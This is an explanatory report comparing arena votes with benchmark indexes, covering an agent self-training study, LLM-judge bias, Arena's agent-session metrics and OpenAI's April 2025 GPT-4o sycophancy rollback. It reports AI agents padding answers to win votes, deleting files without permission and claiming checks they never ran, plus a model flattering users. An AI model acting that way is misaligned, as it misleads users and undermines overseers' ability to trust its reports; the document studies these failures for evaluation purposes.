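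### Why people and benchmarks disagreed

Huang and colleagues think the two evaluations measure different things. Most benchmarks test one skill and require a fixed answer format. The visitors judged whole answers, mostly to their own questions, and preferred answers that were complete and detailed.

The model trained by Muse Spark 1.3 is the clearest example of votes and benchmark scores disagreeing. It learned from long records of step-by-step reasoning and solved 67% of the AIME problems, while none of the other nine models solved more than 20%. But it came ninth in the votes, or eighth with style control. Leaving it out would raise the correlation between benchmark progress and ratings from 0.73 to 0.85.

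Part of the reason is that the two evaluations gave this model different token limits. The benchmarks allowed up to 65,536 tokens on a second attempt, but the arena allowed only 2,048 new tokens per answer. The model's correct AIME answers took a median of 6,475 tokens of reasoning. In 8.6% of its arena answers, it reached the limit before it had finished reasoning, and the site had to ask it for a final answer.

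The low correlations for competition mathematics are also weaker evidence than they seem. Mathematics made up 12% of visitors' questions, so they did care about it. But AIME has only 30 problems, and nine of the ten models solved six or fewer, including three that solved none. A test this hard for most of the models can't rank them reliably, so its scores couldn't have correlated strongly with the votes even if voters had valued mathematical skill most.

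Answer format also caused votes and benchmark scores to disagree. On GPQA Diamond, the model trained by Step 5 Preview left out the required final line in 1,504 of 1,584 answers. It scored 2.3%, although guessing among four options would give 25%. The missing line wouldn't matter to a visitor to the arena, but it could be a serious problem for a company whose software reads the answers automatically.

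The correlation of 0.95 for WildBench probably overstates how well a language model can stand in for voters. WildBench takes its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and most questions in the arena's bank came from the same collection. Language models acting as judges also tend to prefer longer answers, as the voters did. WildBench had the highest correlation of many benchmarks, so luck probably raised the figure somewhat. In a second round of voting, its correlation was 0.79, still clearly above chance.

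Answer length predicted the votes about as well as benchmark progress did. Median answer length correlated with ratings at 0.78. The longer answer won 57% of decisive votes when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

A preference for longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, because many questions need more than a sentence or two. The lowest-rated model, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave answers of fewer than 150 characters 21% of the time. Style control raised its rating by 91 points, but it still came last.

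### After the agents saw the votes

In the second round, each agent received its own model's battles (213 to 276 per model), including the votes, and had three more days to improve the model. People then voted in a new arena, and the researchers repeated the benchmarks. NVIDIA Instruct was in both arenas unchanged, so the researchers could compare each model's rating with the same reference.

The table shows how each model changed between rounds. A positive number in the last column means the model gained on NVIDIA Instruct, with style control.

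| Agent that trained the model | Median answer, in tokens | Benchmark progress | Rating relative to NVIDIA Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 → 508 | +4 | +172 |
| Step 5 Preview | 326 → 322 | +1 | +98 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 342 → 460 | −18 | +68 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 269 → 375 | +3 | +60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 358 → 382 | +3 | +45 |
| Grok 4.7 | 454 → 401 | −1 | +10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 523 → 414 | −2 | +9 |
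| GPT-6 Astra | 519 → 305 | +11 | +6 |
| Kimi K3 | 394 → 468 | 0 | −13 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 335 → 322 | +4 | −14 |

Eight of the ten models gained on the reference, and the median gain was 28 points. The reference's own rating was uncertain by about 105 points in either direction in the first round and 49 in the second. An error in that rating shifts all ten gaps by the same amount, so the eight gains are weaker evidence of improvement than eight independent gains would be. Probably only the DeepSeek-trained model's gain is too large to be chance.

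The study also had no comparison group of agents that got three more days without seeing any votes. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, it can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the extra training.

The changes in votes and in benchmark progress showed no clear relationship. Their correlation was −0.19, with a 95% interval from about −0.7 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible. An error in the reference's rating wouldn't affect the correlation, because it would leave the order of the ten changes the same.

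The correlation between benchmark progress and style-controlled ratings fell from 0.72 in the first round to 0.30 in the second. With ten models, a fall that large could easily be chance. The range of style-controlled ratings also narrowed, from 208 points to 132. Faults in answer format contributed too. The MiniMax-trained model came second among the agents' models in the votes but eighth on benchmarks, largely because it had stopped ending its answers in the format that the scoring software reads.

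Some agents learned to win votes with longer answers. One treated length as "the only lever" on votes and changed its training answers and instructions to produce longer responses. By contrast, the Astra-trained model's median answer became about 40% shorter. The model stayed level with NVIDIA Instruct under style control, but without it fell from 21 points behind to 93. When the researchers ran 65 extra battles between the two, NVIDIA Instruct won 39 and the Astra-trained model won 18. Style control estimates the result if both models' answers were the same length, but these voters were comparing answers of different lengths.

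StrongREJECT measures safety by scoring how useful a model's answers to harmful requests are, so a lower score is safer. The MiniMax-trained model became less safe by this measure, with its score rising from 2.6 to 24.5 out of 100, even though its vote-based rating relative to the reference rose by 68 points.

The agent reported that it trained the model on the model's own answers to public prompts and not on the battles, so this result doesn't show that learning from votes made the model less safe. The DeepSeek-trained model, which was trained on the votes and gained the most in them, improved from 12.2 to 1.2 on the same test. The agents' instructions never mentioned safety, so the results mainly show that votes can rise whether safety gets better or worse.

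### Current leaderboards side by side

Votes and structured tests agree on which public models are much better than others, but they often rank the leaders differently. The next table compares Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The index scores for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 come from Epoch AI, and the other index scores appeared in the section on indexes. The scores come from different updates of the index, so gaps of a few points mean little.

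| Model | Place on Arena, of 427 | Arena rating | Epoch AI index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6 | 1504 | 162.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 1503 | 155.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 1502 | 174 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 | 1502 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 1501 | 156.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 79 | | 149.6 |
| GPT-5 | 113 | | 150 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 204 or 239, depending on the version | | 130 |

The rank correlation between votes and benchmark scores is 0.71 across all eight models, but −0.10 across the five Claude models at the top. The apparent agreement in the full set therefore depends on including the three older models.

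The five Claude models' ratings are within 3 points of each other, but their index scores span 18 points. At the recent rate of improvement, index scores would take more than a year to rise that much.

The most striking case is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, four months before Claude Fable 5. Arena scored Fable 5 at 1506 and Opus 4.6 at 1505 in an autumn listing, before the Gemini 4 models joined. The two were still 1 point apart in November.

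Structured tests separated successive Claude models more clearly than user votes did. On the Intelligence Index in July, Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than Opus 4.6, scored 56 points and Fable 5 scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Epoch AI also scored Fable 5 higher than Opus 4.6, by 7 points, but that gap is less certain because the range for Opus 4.6 runs from 152.3 to 163.1.

Other developers' models show similar disagreements:

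- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 57 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, one point below Claude Opus 5.5's score at the launch of version 5. In Arena's text votes, Opus 5.5 has 1507 points, while GPT-6 Astra is outside the top fifteen and so has at most 1493.
- Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fast and cheap model, ranked tenth on the Intelligence Index in early September, as Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports. In November it had 1498 points in the text votes, only 4 fewer than Claude Fable 5.2.
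- Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Gemini 4 Neon did slightly better than Gemini 4 Carbon. Arena's voters put Carbon 15 points ahead.

The last case may be due to chance. Artificial Analysis published its result for Neon on 18 November, only four days before the date of the Arena leaderboard, so Neon probably had few votes. A model with the minimum of 1,000 votes has a margin of error of about 22 points.

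### Why an older model kept up in the votes

Several explanations could account for the near tie between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.

Random error is too small to mask a large difference between the two models. If each had 20,000 votes, the margin of error on Fable 5's 1-point lead would be about 7 points, so its true lead would probably be at most 8 points, or an expected 51% of votes. Bakshi and colleagues found that direct battles between related models tend to be more decisive than their ratings imply, but multiplying a 1-point gap by 1.2 to account for this makes almost no difference.

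Arena's standard ratings already include style control, which adjusts for answer length, so a preference for long answers probably isn't what keeps Opus 4.6 level with Fable 5. The adjustment could hide some of Fable 5's advantage if Fable 5 writes longer answers because it explains more. Comparing the two models' ratings with and without style control would test this. The adjustment doesn't cover tone, so voters may also like the way Opus 4.6 writes.

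Easy prompts can hide a difference between two models, because voters have little reason to prefer either when both answer well. If Fable 5 won 65% of votes on the hardest 2% of prompts and 50% on the rest, its overall share would be 50.3%, a lead of about 2 Elo points. If the hard prompts made up 10% of the total, the lead would be about 10 Elo points.

Arena's separate ranking for software and IT prompts is a partial test, because programming questions are often difficult and voters can sometimes run the code. This ranking uses 3.1 million votes, a third of the total. Fable 5 scores 1538 and Opus 4.6 scores 1537, the same one-point gap as before. The newer Opus 5.5 scores 1534, and Fable 5.2 isn't in the top fifteen, which puts it at least 10 points behind Opus 4.6.

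So a shortage of software questions doesn't explain the tie. Easy questions might still explain it, because this ranking selects prompts by subject, not difficulty, and a request for a three-line script counts as much as one for a difficult fix. Subject does matter for some models, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol are both in the top fifteen for software but not for text overall.

**Short chats.** A small difference in reliability matters much more in a long task than in a single answer. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, and any mistake makes the whole task fail. Over 50 steps, the first succeeds 61% of the time and the second 36%. In a one-step battle, where voters pick the correct answer if only one is correct and otherwise choose at random, the first model would get 50.5% of votes. That is a lead of 3 or 4 rating points, which would take tens of thousands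 of votes to detect.

Results from structured tests fit this explanation. In July, Claude Opus 5 led Fable 5 by only 1 point on the Intelligence Index as a whole, but by 146 points on AA-Briefcase, where a model may work for hundreds of turns. With a 146-point lead on that rating scale, Opus 5 would be expected to win 70% of comparisons. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on AutomationBench when partly finished workflows earned partial credit, but completed only 41.6% of the workflows without missing an objective or breaking a rule.

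Short chats seem the most likely of these explanations to matter, probably together with easy prompts. The evidence is indirect, because none of these results comes from people judging Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 on the same long tasks.

The index's choice of tests may also make the difference look larger than it would be in everyday use. Evaluators replace tests that have become too easy, while Arena still counts votes on easy questions. In February, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 led GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. By July, Opus 5 was more than 100 points ahead of Fable 5 on a revised version of that test. Newer models had overtaken Opus 4.6 on the hardest work, but an older model can still do easier tasks well, such as writing a wedding speech.

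## Evaluations that combine both methods

The last section compared votes on short chats with grades on long tasks, so both the work and the judging differed. Some evaluations combine features of both methods. AA-Briefcase uses fixed tasks but ranks models partly by comparing their answers in pairs. Agent Arena, which Arena launched in June 2026, uses real tasks from users but measures how the work goes instead of asking for votes. Arena-Hard, WildBench and AutoEval are meant to predict how people would vote, without collecting new votes.

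### Pairwise comparison on fixed tasks

AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks across four business scenarios, each covering several weeks of simulated work. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same files. For later weeks, these can include standard versions of the earlier work, so a mistake in the first week doesn't carry over into the third. A model can't ask questions, so when it submits its files, it has to list any assumptions it made.

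The grading has three parts:

- **Task success:** a language model checks each submission against a pass/fail rubric.
- **Analytical quality:** a judge sees two submissions for the same task and picks the one with the deeper, better-structured analysis, or calls a tie.
- **Presentation:** a judge picks the more professionally presented of two submissions, or calls a tie.

The rubric produces pass rates and the other two parts produce wins and losses, so the results can't simply be averaged. Artificial Analysis turns the rubric results into synthetic matches. A program compares two models' rubric results and records a winner, as if a judge had chosen between them. For example, a plan for the grooming van that met 18 of the 25 criteria would beat one that met 15.

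This puts all three parts on one scale, but it discards the absolute information in the rubric. A criterion that every model fails has no effect on the ratings, because it can't help either side in a match. Someone who wants to know how often a model's work is fully correct still needs the pass rate.

Since version 1.1, Artificial Analysis has fitted the matches with Crowd-BT, a variant of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for unreliable judges:

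P(judge prefers A to B) = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p),

where p is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability for A and η (eta) is the judge's reliability. With η = 1, this is the ordinary model. With η = 0.5, the judge's choices are coin tosses, however different the submissions are.

The general form of Crowd-BT gives each judge a separate reliability. Artificial Analysis estimates reliability for each part of the grading from past AA-Briefcase judgments. The synthetic matches need no allowance for error because a program decides them by a fixed rule.

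Suppose judges prefer model A to model B in 64% of comparisons. An ordinary fit gives A a lead of 100 points. If η, the probability that a judgment is correct, is 0.9, then A's win rate without judging errors, p, satisfies 0.64 = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). This gives p = 0.675, a lead of 127 points. The gap widens because some of B's wins are treated as judging errors. This is consistent with Artificial Analysis' report that the new method changed the ratings but mostly preserved their order.

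Crowd-BT also makes upsets less influential. Suppose a model had a 99% chance of deserving to win a match but lost. Setting η = 0.9 raises the probability of that loss from 1% to about 11%, and the loss affects the ratings less than a tenth as strongly as in an ordinary fit. Arena's ratings lack this protection, which is partly why two surprising votes were enough to change the leader in the study by Huang, Shen and colleagues.

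A reliability parameter can only account for random mistakes, though. If all the judges consistently prefer a polished report with a wrong total, they will look reliable because they agree.

Artificial Analysis sets the rating scale by assigning 1,000 points to GPT-5.5 at medium effort. To convert each combined rating to an index value, it subtracts 500, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1.

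AA-Briefcase has a 15% weight in the Intelligence Index, so a rating of 1500 adds 7.5 points to the index. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1811 adds 9.8 points, and Claude Opus 5.5's 1796 adds 9.7. A lead of 100 rating points, which means winning 64% of matches, adds only 0.75 points.

When the company adds a model, it freezes the rating used in that model's index score. In a joint fit, each new competitor slightly changes the older ratings, so without the freeze a model's index score could fall because another model was released. However, the freeze also preserves the effect of any luck in a model's first matches, even if later matches would have corrected it.

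GDPval-AA, which is no longer in the index, uses only pairwise comparison. Its 220 tasks come from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional work, and a panel of LLM judges compares the finished files. Version 2.1 fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points. A rating of 1500 would therefore be 100 points below the reference model on GDPval-AA but 500 points above the reference model on AA-Briefcase, so ratings from the two evaluations can't be compared.

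A convincing report with a serious mistake is more likely to score well on GDPval-AA than on a test with a separate rubric, because the judges have no rubric to help them catch the mistake. But they can reward a good idea that no rubric writer anticipated.

### When a language model does the voting

A language model used as a judge may favour its own responses. Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose those same responses. If people chose a model's answer in 40% of comparisons, for example, the same model as judge would choose it in 68%.

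Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that much of a strong judge model's preference for its own answers reflects real quality, but that a harmful bias remains where the judge itself makes mistakes. This is a concern for AA-Briefcase, where a judge will often be comparing work that it couldn't have done correctly. Even the best model at launch met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks.

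Artificial Analysis splits the pairwise comparisons evenly among three judges: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. If each judge picked its own developer's model 60% of the time against an equally good competitor, the biases would cancel out on average in a match between an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. But a Claude model facing an equally good DeepSeek model would win (60% + 50% + 50%)/3 = 53.3% of comparisons, a lead of 23 rating points. Judges' bias toward their own developers therefore distorts matches among the three developers less than their matches against other developers. The effect on the Intelligence Index would be small, since 23 rating points correspond to less than 0.2 index points.

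The judge also has no use for the work it compares, and has only the task description and a general idea of good presentation to go on. An Arena user who asked for a business plan, by contrast, knows whether it is for a bank or a sceptical relative, and can tell whether it would help. Because the tasks are fixed, the ranking won't reflect new kinds of requests from users. But every model faces the same work, and Artificial Analysis can rerun the comparisons whenever it wants.

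In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, from November 2026, Arena had computer-using agents test the applications they were grading. By clicking the buttons, an agent may notice that a booking form is broken even though its code looks fine. When Arena used this kind of testing as the only reward in training, the resulting model gained 50 Arena points.

### Measured behaviour in real sessions

Agent Arena uses real users but does not ask them to compare two answers. A user gives a job, such as building a website or analysing a spreadsheet, to an agent (a model that works through several steps with tools). The site chooses the model at random for each session.

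The jobs are much longer than ordinary chats. In one week, Arena counted 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code and 10.8% were research and lookup. Sessions averaged about 16 tool calls, and users downloaded more than 50,000 files.

*Computer Agent Arena* takes a more traditional approach to similar work. On that platform, *Computer Agent Arena* (2026) explains, two agents operate cloud-hosted computers, and the user's preference between them is converted into structured feedback. Arena instead calculated its first agent ranking from five signals:

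- **Confirmed success:** whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove".
- **Praise or complaint:** whether messages such as "this is exactly what I needed" outnumber messages such as "this is broken".
- **Steerability:** whether the agent fixes a mistake after the user corrects it.
- **Bash recovery:** how many attempts the agent needs to get a working command after an error on the command line (bash is a common command-line program).
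- **Tool hallucination:** whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist.

LMArena also mentioned file downloads and retries in its changelog's launch notice. Downloads were not among the five signals, and retries counted only through bash recovery. A download is ambiguous evidence of quality, since people also download a file to find out whether it is good.

For each signal, Arena calculates a net improvement:

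net improvement of model A = average outcome in A's sessions − average outcome over all models.

It usually counts every model equally in the second average, however many sessions each has had, and gives recent sessions more weight. It then averages the results across the signals.

If three models succeed in 70%, 64% and 58% of tasks, the average is 64% and their net improvements are +6, 0 and −6 points. If a fourth model joins and succeeds in only 40%, the average falls to 58% and the first model's net improvement doubles to +12, even though it still succeeds in 70% of tasks. On 13 August 2026, Arena (2026) listed a net improvement of 12.19% for Claude Opus 5 and 10.86% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can compare those two figures with each other, but not with figures from a month when the site had different models.

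Both models in a battle answer the same prompt, but in Agent Arena one model may get a simple web page and another a faulty trading program. Random assignment makes the jobs equally hard on average, but only over many sessions. By mid-August, Arena had about 1.8 million sessions for 49 models, or roughly 37,000 per model. With that many measured outcomes, a success rate of 64% would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point.

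Random assignment doesn't solve the problem of users who leave without giving feedback. Suppose model A satisfies 70% of its users and model B satisfies 50%. One in ten users clicks a feedback button, except among those disappointed by B, who tend to give up and click only one time in twenty. Among users who click, A's success rate is 70% and B's is 67%, so a real difference of 20 points looks like 3. Signals that Arena can read from every session, such as command-line errors, don't have this problem, but they are a less direct measure of whether users got what they wanted.

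### Signals that rewarded the wrong thing

On 30 September 2026, Arena redefined steerability. The old score measured only what happened after a user corrected a model, so a model that needed no corrections earned no credit, which could reverse a ranking.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Corrections by users | 50 | 200 |
| Mistakes fixed after a correction | 35 | 160 |
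| Old score: share of corrections that worked | 70% | 80% |
| Mistakes left unfixed | 15 | 40 |
| Answers that needed no correction | 95% | 80% |

Model B scores higher on the old measure although its users had to correct it four times as often and ended up with more unfixed mistakes. Model A's lower score might not mean that it is worse at fixing mistakes, because if it avoids the easy ones, those it does make will tend to be harder to fix. The new score covers every answer that Arena can judge and gives repeated corrections more weight than a single correction that the model resolves immediately.

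Arena replaced its bash recovery score with Bash Reliability on 12 October for a similar reason. The old score used only sessions in which a command had failed, so a model that never made an error got no credit. It also counted any later successful command as a recovery, even one unrelated to the failure. Bash Reliability measures failures per command, and many models moved when Arena introduced it.

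Failure detection had also been faulty. Simple rules treated a search that correctly found nothing as an error, and missed some real errors in chains of commands. An LLM judge now assesses the purpose and outcome of each command. This is probably more accurate, but part of a behavioural measure now depends on a language model's judgment.

The new score has its own weakness, because an agent can lower its failure rate by running more easy commands. Four failures in 20 commands is a rate of 20%. If the agent adds 20 commands that list files and all succeed, the rate falls to 10%. Users wouldn't benefit, and the job would take longer.

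By November, Arena had replaced the percentages with a point scale and added separate rankings for coding, office work and chat. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions on 22 November, the same date as the text leaderboard in the previous section. The index combined task completion, praise and complaints, steerability and bash reliability. The table below shows four models at maximum effort, alongside their ratings from ordinary text votes.

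| Model | Text votes | Coding Index | Task completion alone | Median cost per task | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 | 1487 | 1338 | $33.11 | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 | 1380 | 1334 | $8.60 | 26 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | at most 1493 | 1279 | 1298 | $13.43 | 27 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502 | 1263 | 1243 | $16.98 | 30 minutes |

The Coding Index has its own scale, so a lead of 107 points on it doesn't translate into a share of votes. Even so, Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 were level in text votes but 224 points apart in coding sessions. Both results come from users of the same website, and they support the idea that some differences between models appear in longer work but not in short chats. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the tasks differ in subject as well as length, and the models may have run at different effort settings in the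 text arena.

The ranking also depends on which signals are counted. On task completion alone, Fable 5.2 led Opus 5.5 by only 4 points, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1346, ahead of both. Most of Fable 5.2's large lead on the index must therefore come from the other signals. Someone who cares only about task completion has little reason to pay four times as much for Fable 5.2.

### Failures that users may not notice

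Approval and praise depend on what the user sees. A user may happily approve a finished website without knowing that the agent deleted an old folder on the way. The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on 8 October 2026, looks for failures of this kind in about 90,000 agent sessions with 27 models. It includes three types:

- **Unauthorised actions:** the agent does something it had no permission to do, such as deleting files.
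- **False attribution:** the agent credits something to the wrong source.
- **Deceptive completion:** the agent presents work as finished or checked when it isn't.

Arena had already described the last of these in June and called it "bluffing". When a request had several parts, agents usually covered all of them. Otherwise, they typically left one part incomplete, and in rarer cases they hid this.

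According to Arena, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the top scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones. But even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run.

This index draws on real sessions, which is its main strength. AutomationBench also penalises forbidden actions, but a model might recognise the simulated apps as a test and behave more carefully. However, serious failures are rare, so the index has difficulty telling similar models apart. Its 90,000 sessions come to about 3,300 per model. A model that fails in 1% of them has about 33 failures, and its failure rate has a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point. The difference between that model and one that fails in 1.5% of sessions would fall just short of statistical significance.

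Many of these judgments are also harder than counting errors. For example, two careful readers could disagree about whether "tidy up this project" gave an agent permission to delete a folder.

Since July 2026, Arena has also offered a version of its text and search rankings that accounts for factual accuracy as well as votes. This addresses the problem that fluent but wrong answers can fool voters, but it makes the ranking depend on how well Arena can check facts without an answer key.

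### Predicting votes without voters

Collecting enough votes on a new model can take days, and a developer may want to compare fifty versions before releasing any. Arena-Hard and WildBench, both from 2024, replace the voters with an LLM judge but keep prompts that real users wrote.

Arena-Hard starts with about 200,000 prompts from Arena. Its designers grouped them by topic and had a language model score each prompt for qualities such as being specific, complex and dependent on expert knowledge. They dropped the groups with low scores and took 500 prompts from the rest. To test a model, a judge compares its answer to each prompt with the answer of a fixed reference model, called an anchor. The judge makes each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, so that a preference for the first position cancels out.

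WildBench has 1,024 tasks from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Language models filtered out easy requests, and people reviewed the rest. Each task has a checklist for the judge to consider, which makes the comparison a little more like rubric grading. WildBench uses three anchors of different strengths. It can also turn a narrow win into a tie if the winning answer is much longer, which is a cruder form of style control.

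Both methods save work by comparing each model with an anchor instead of with every other model. For 30 models, this takes 30 pairings instead of 435, but the result depends on the choice of anchor.

| Anchor | Better model beats it | Weaker model beats it | Difference, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as the better model | 50.0% | 42.9% | 2.3 |
| 600 points stronger | 3.1% | 2.3% | 0.7 |

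The first anchor would probably reveal which model is better. The second is so strong that both models nearly always lose to it, and the few exceptions are mostly luck. If an anchor is very weak, both models nearly always win, and the few exceptions are again mostly luck. As models improve, an anchor that once worked well gradually becomes too weak.

In research from 2026 on how to choose anchors, such rankings matched the human ranking at only about 0.48 on Kendall's tau. This is another measure of how similarly two lists order the same models:

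tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Twenty models form 190 pairs. A tau of 0.48 means the two lists rank about 141 of them in the same order and 49 in the opposite order. The judge would therefore pick the same winner as the voters in about three out of four pairs, compared with half by guessing.

Kendall's tau is usually lower than Spearman's rho for the same lists. If the underlying scores follow a normal distribution, a tau of 0.48 corresponds to a rho of about 0.67. That is well below the 0.95 for WildBench in *RSI Arena*, but not much below that study's 0.73 for benchmark progress as a whole.

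**AutoEval.** Arena's own substitute for voters, which it launched on 30 July 2026, learns from the votes directly. Arena trained a reward model, which gives any answer a single score, on millions of past votes. It then rates a new model in four steps:

1. It takes prompts and answers from recent real battles.
2. It has the new model answer the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a partial vote. Scores of 1.4 and 1.0, for example, would give the first answer 60% of a vote and the second 40%.
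4. It adds these votes to the human votes on other models and fits the ratings as usual.

Arena says its text reward model predicts people's choices 8–10% more accurately than leading general-purpose models do as judges. Many battles have no obvious winner, so voters often decide by taste, which a model can learn better from votes than from a general instruction to pick the better answer.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate models released later. The resulting ranking correlated with the one from human votes at above 0.98. The models seem to have varied widely in strength, so this correlation is weak evidence of how well AutoEval ranks close rivals. In a more informative second test, AutoEval picked the right model over 90% of the time when two models were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than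 15 points apart.

That precision is useful, because people would have to cast about 9,000 votes on each model to establish a 10-point difference. But it isn't enough to rank the leading models, because the five compared in the first section were all within 10 points of each other.

If visitors miss factual errors or prefer long answers, a reward model trained on their votes will tend to do the same. Human preferences also change, and Arena says that keeping up with them requires continued training. This is a good reason to replace AutoEval scores with human votes as they arrive, as Arena does. A developer with a similar reward model could also train its own models to score well on it, and that training could exploit any mistakes in the reward model.

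Researchers can also weight the questions in an ordinary benchmark so that its scores predict users' opinions. A simple average counts every question equally, although some matter much more to users than others. To set the weights, researchers can collect user ratings for a group of models and find the weights that make the benchmark scores best match those ratings. A 2026 study did this to predict user satisfaction with audio models.

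The method takes few resources to run once the weights exist. If questions about following a correction get large weights and trivia questions get almost none, a developer also learns something about what users value that votes alone wouldn't reveal.

The weights can overfit because there are usually far more questions than models. With 50 questions and 10 models, some set of weights will nearly always reproduce the user ratings perfectly, even if the ratings are random numbers. A close fit to the models used to choose the weights is therefore no evidence that the method works. The weights have to predict user satisfaction with other models, preferably newer ones, because every current model may correctly answer a question that separated last year's models.

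## Using both measures to release or choose a model

Developers look at both user preferences and test scores before they release a language model, then choose which results to publish. Buyers have to decide what to do when the published results favour different models.

### What developers cite at launch

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* cited GDPval-AA, AutomationBench, ARC-AGI-3 and several other tests, along with praise from customers who had early access. Its text gives no arena rating or Intelligence Index score. Anthropic may not have been hiding bad results, since the model scored 61 on the index, just ahead of Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that at the end of July the model also led Arena's front-end coding ranking with 1705 points, 29 more than the runner-up, but wasn't in the top five for text.

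OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published in September, cites the Intelligence Index even though Astra scored 61.2, well below Claude Fable 5.1's 65.7. It gives no arena rating. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October, it cited the model's first place on Vals AI's index of professional work, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). Google also reported that its own engineers submitted over 35% more agent-written code with Argon and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. Results from real work are closer to what a buyer wants to know, but they are hard to interpret without knowing what the engineers used before.

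Some earlier Google announcements gave arena ratings more prominence. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, from November 2025, opened its results with an arena rating of 1501. The results table in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*, from April 2026, lists the Arena text rating above all the fixed tests. In 2025, Google reported a 24-point gain for an update to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which corresponds to winning about 53% of votes against the previous version. Google had also improved the model's style and structure in response to feedback, which may explain part of the gain.

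These examples are too few to establish a trend. One likely reason for leaving out arena ratings is that developers now promote their leading models largely for long tasks with tools, which votes on short chats hardly measure. Another possible reason is that many votes on a new model arrive only after its release.

Developers sometimes run third-party tests themselves, as Anthropic did with Frontier-Bench. OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions for FrontierCode, such as to avoid unrelated clean-up, and said it hadn't optimised them for the test. Astra scored 53.3% on the main version and Claude Fable 5 scored 53.5%, so even a small effect from the instructions could have changed which model ranked higher.

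Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 for Anthropic before release and gave it a score of 66. When a safety filter flagged a request, an older Claude model answered instead, and these answers made up about 4% of the output. The score therefore measures the service customers get, not Fable 5.1 alone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a developer weighing these signals against each other and getting it wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks it used before releasing an update:

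- automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness
- hands-on sessions with experienced staff, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks"
- safety tests, some of which could block a release
- a trial with a small number of ChatGPT users, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

OpenAI's new version did well in automated tests, and users in the trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, mainly in tone and style. None of them explicitly reported flattery, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because users in the trial had liked it.

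The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

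These ratings came from ChatGPT users, not from voters in a blind arena. The trial measured the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would probably do well in it. The automated tests didn't measure flattery, so good results on them were no evidence that the model was free of it. Neither positive result could therefore have settled the testers' doubts.

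Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving the automated tests and user trial more weight than the expert testers' doubts. That is a fair criticism of this release, but it doesn't follow that such doubts should always stop a release. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. A vague doubt is a good reason to investigate. If OpenAI had delayed the release to find out what felt off, it might have identified the flattery and written a test for it.

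OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Arena votes have the same limitation, because a visitor judges an answer within minutes and can't know whether its advice will turn out badly.

OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and said that problems with behaviour could block a release even if user trials look good. Buyers who combine scores must also decide whether popularity can make up for a serious fault.

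### Three ways to combine scores

The simplest method is a weighted average. Arena ratings and test scores use different scales, so a buyer first has to convert them, usually with

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

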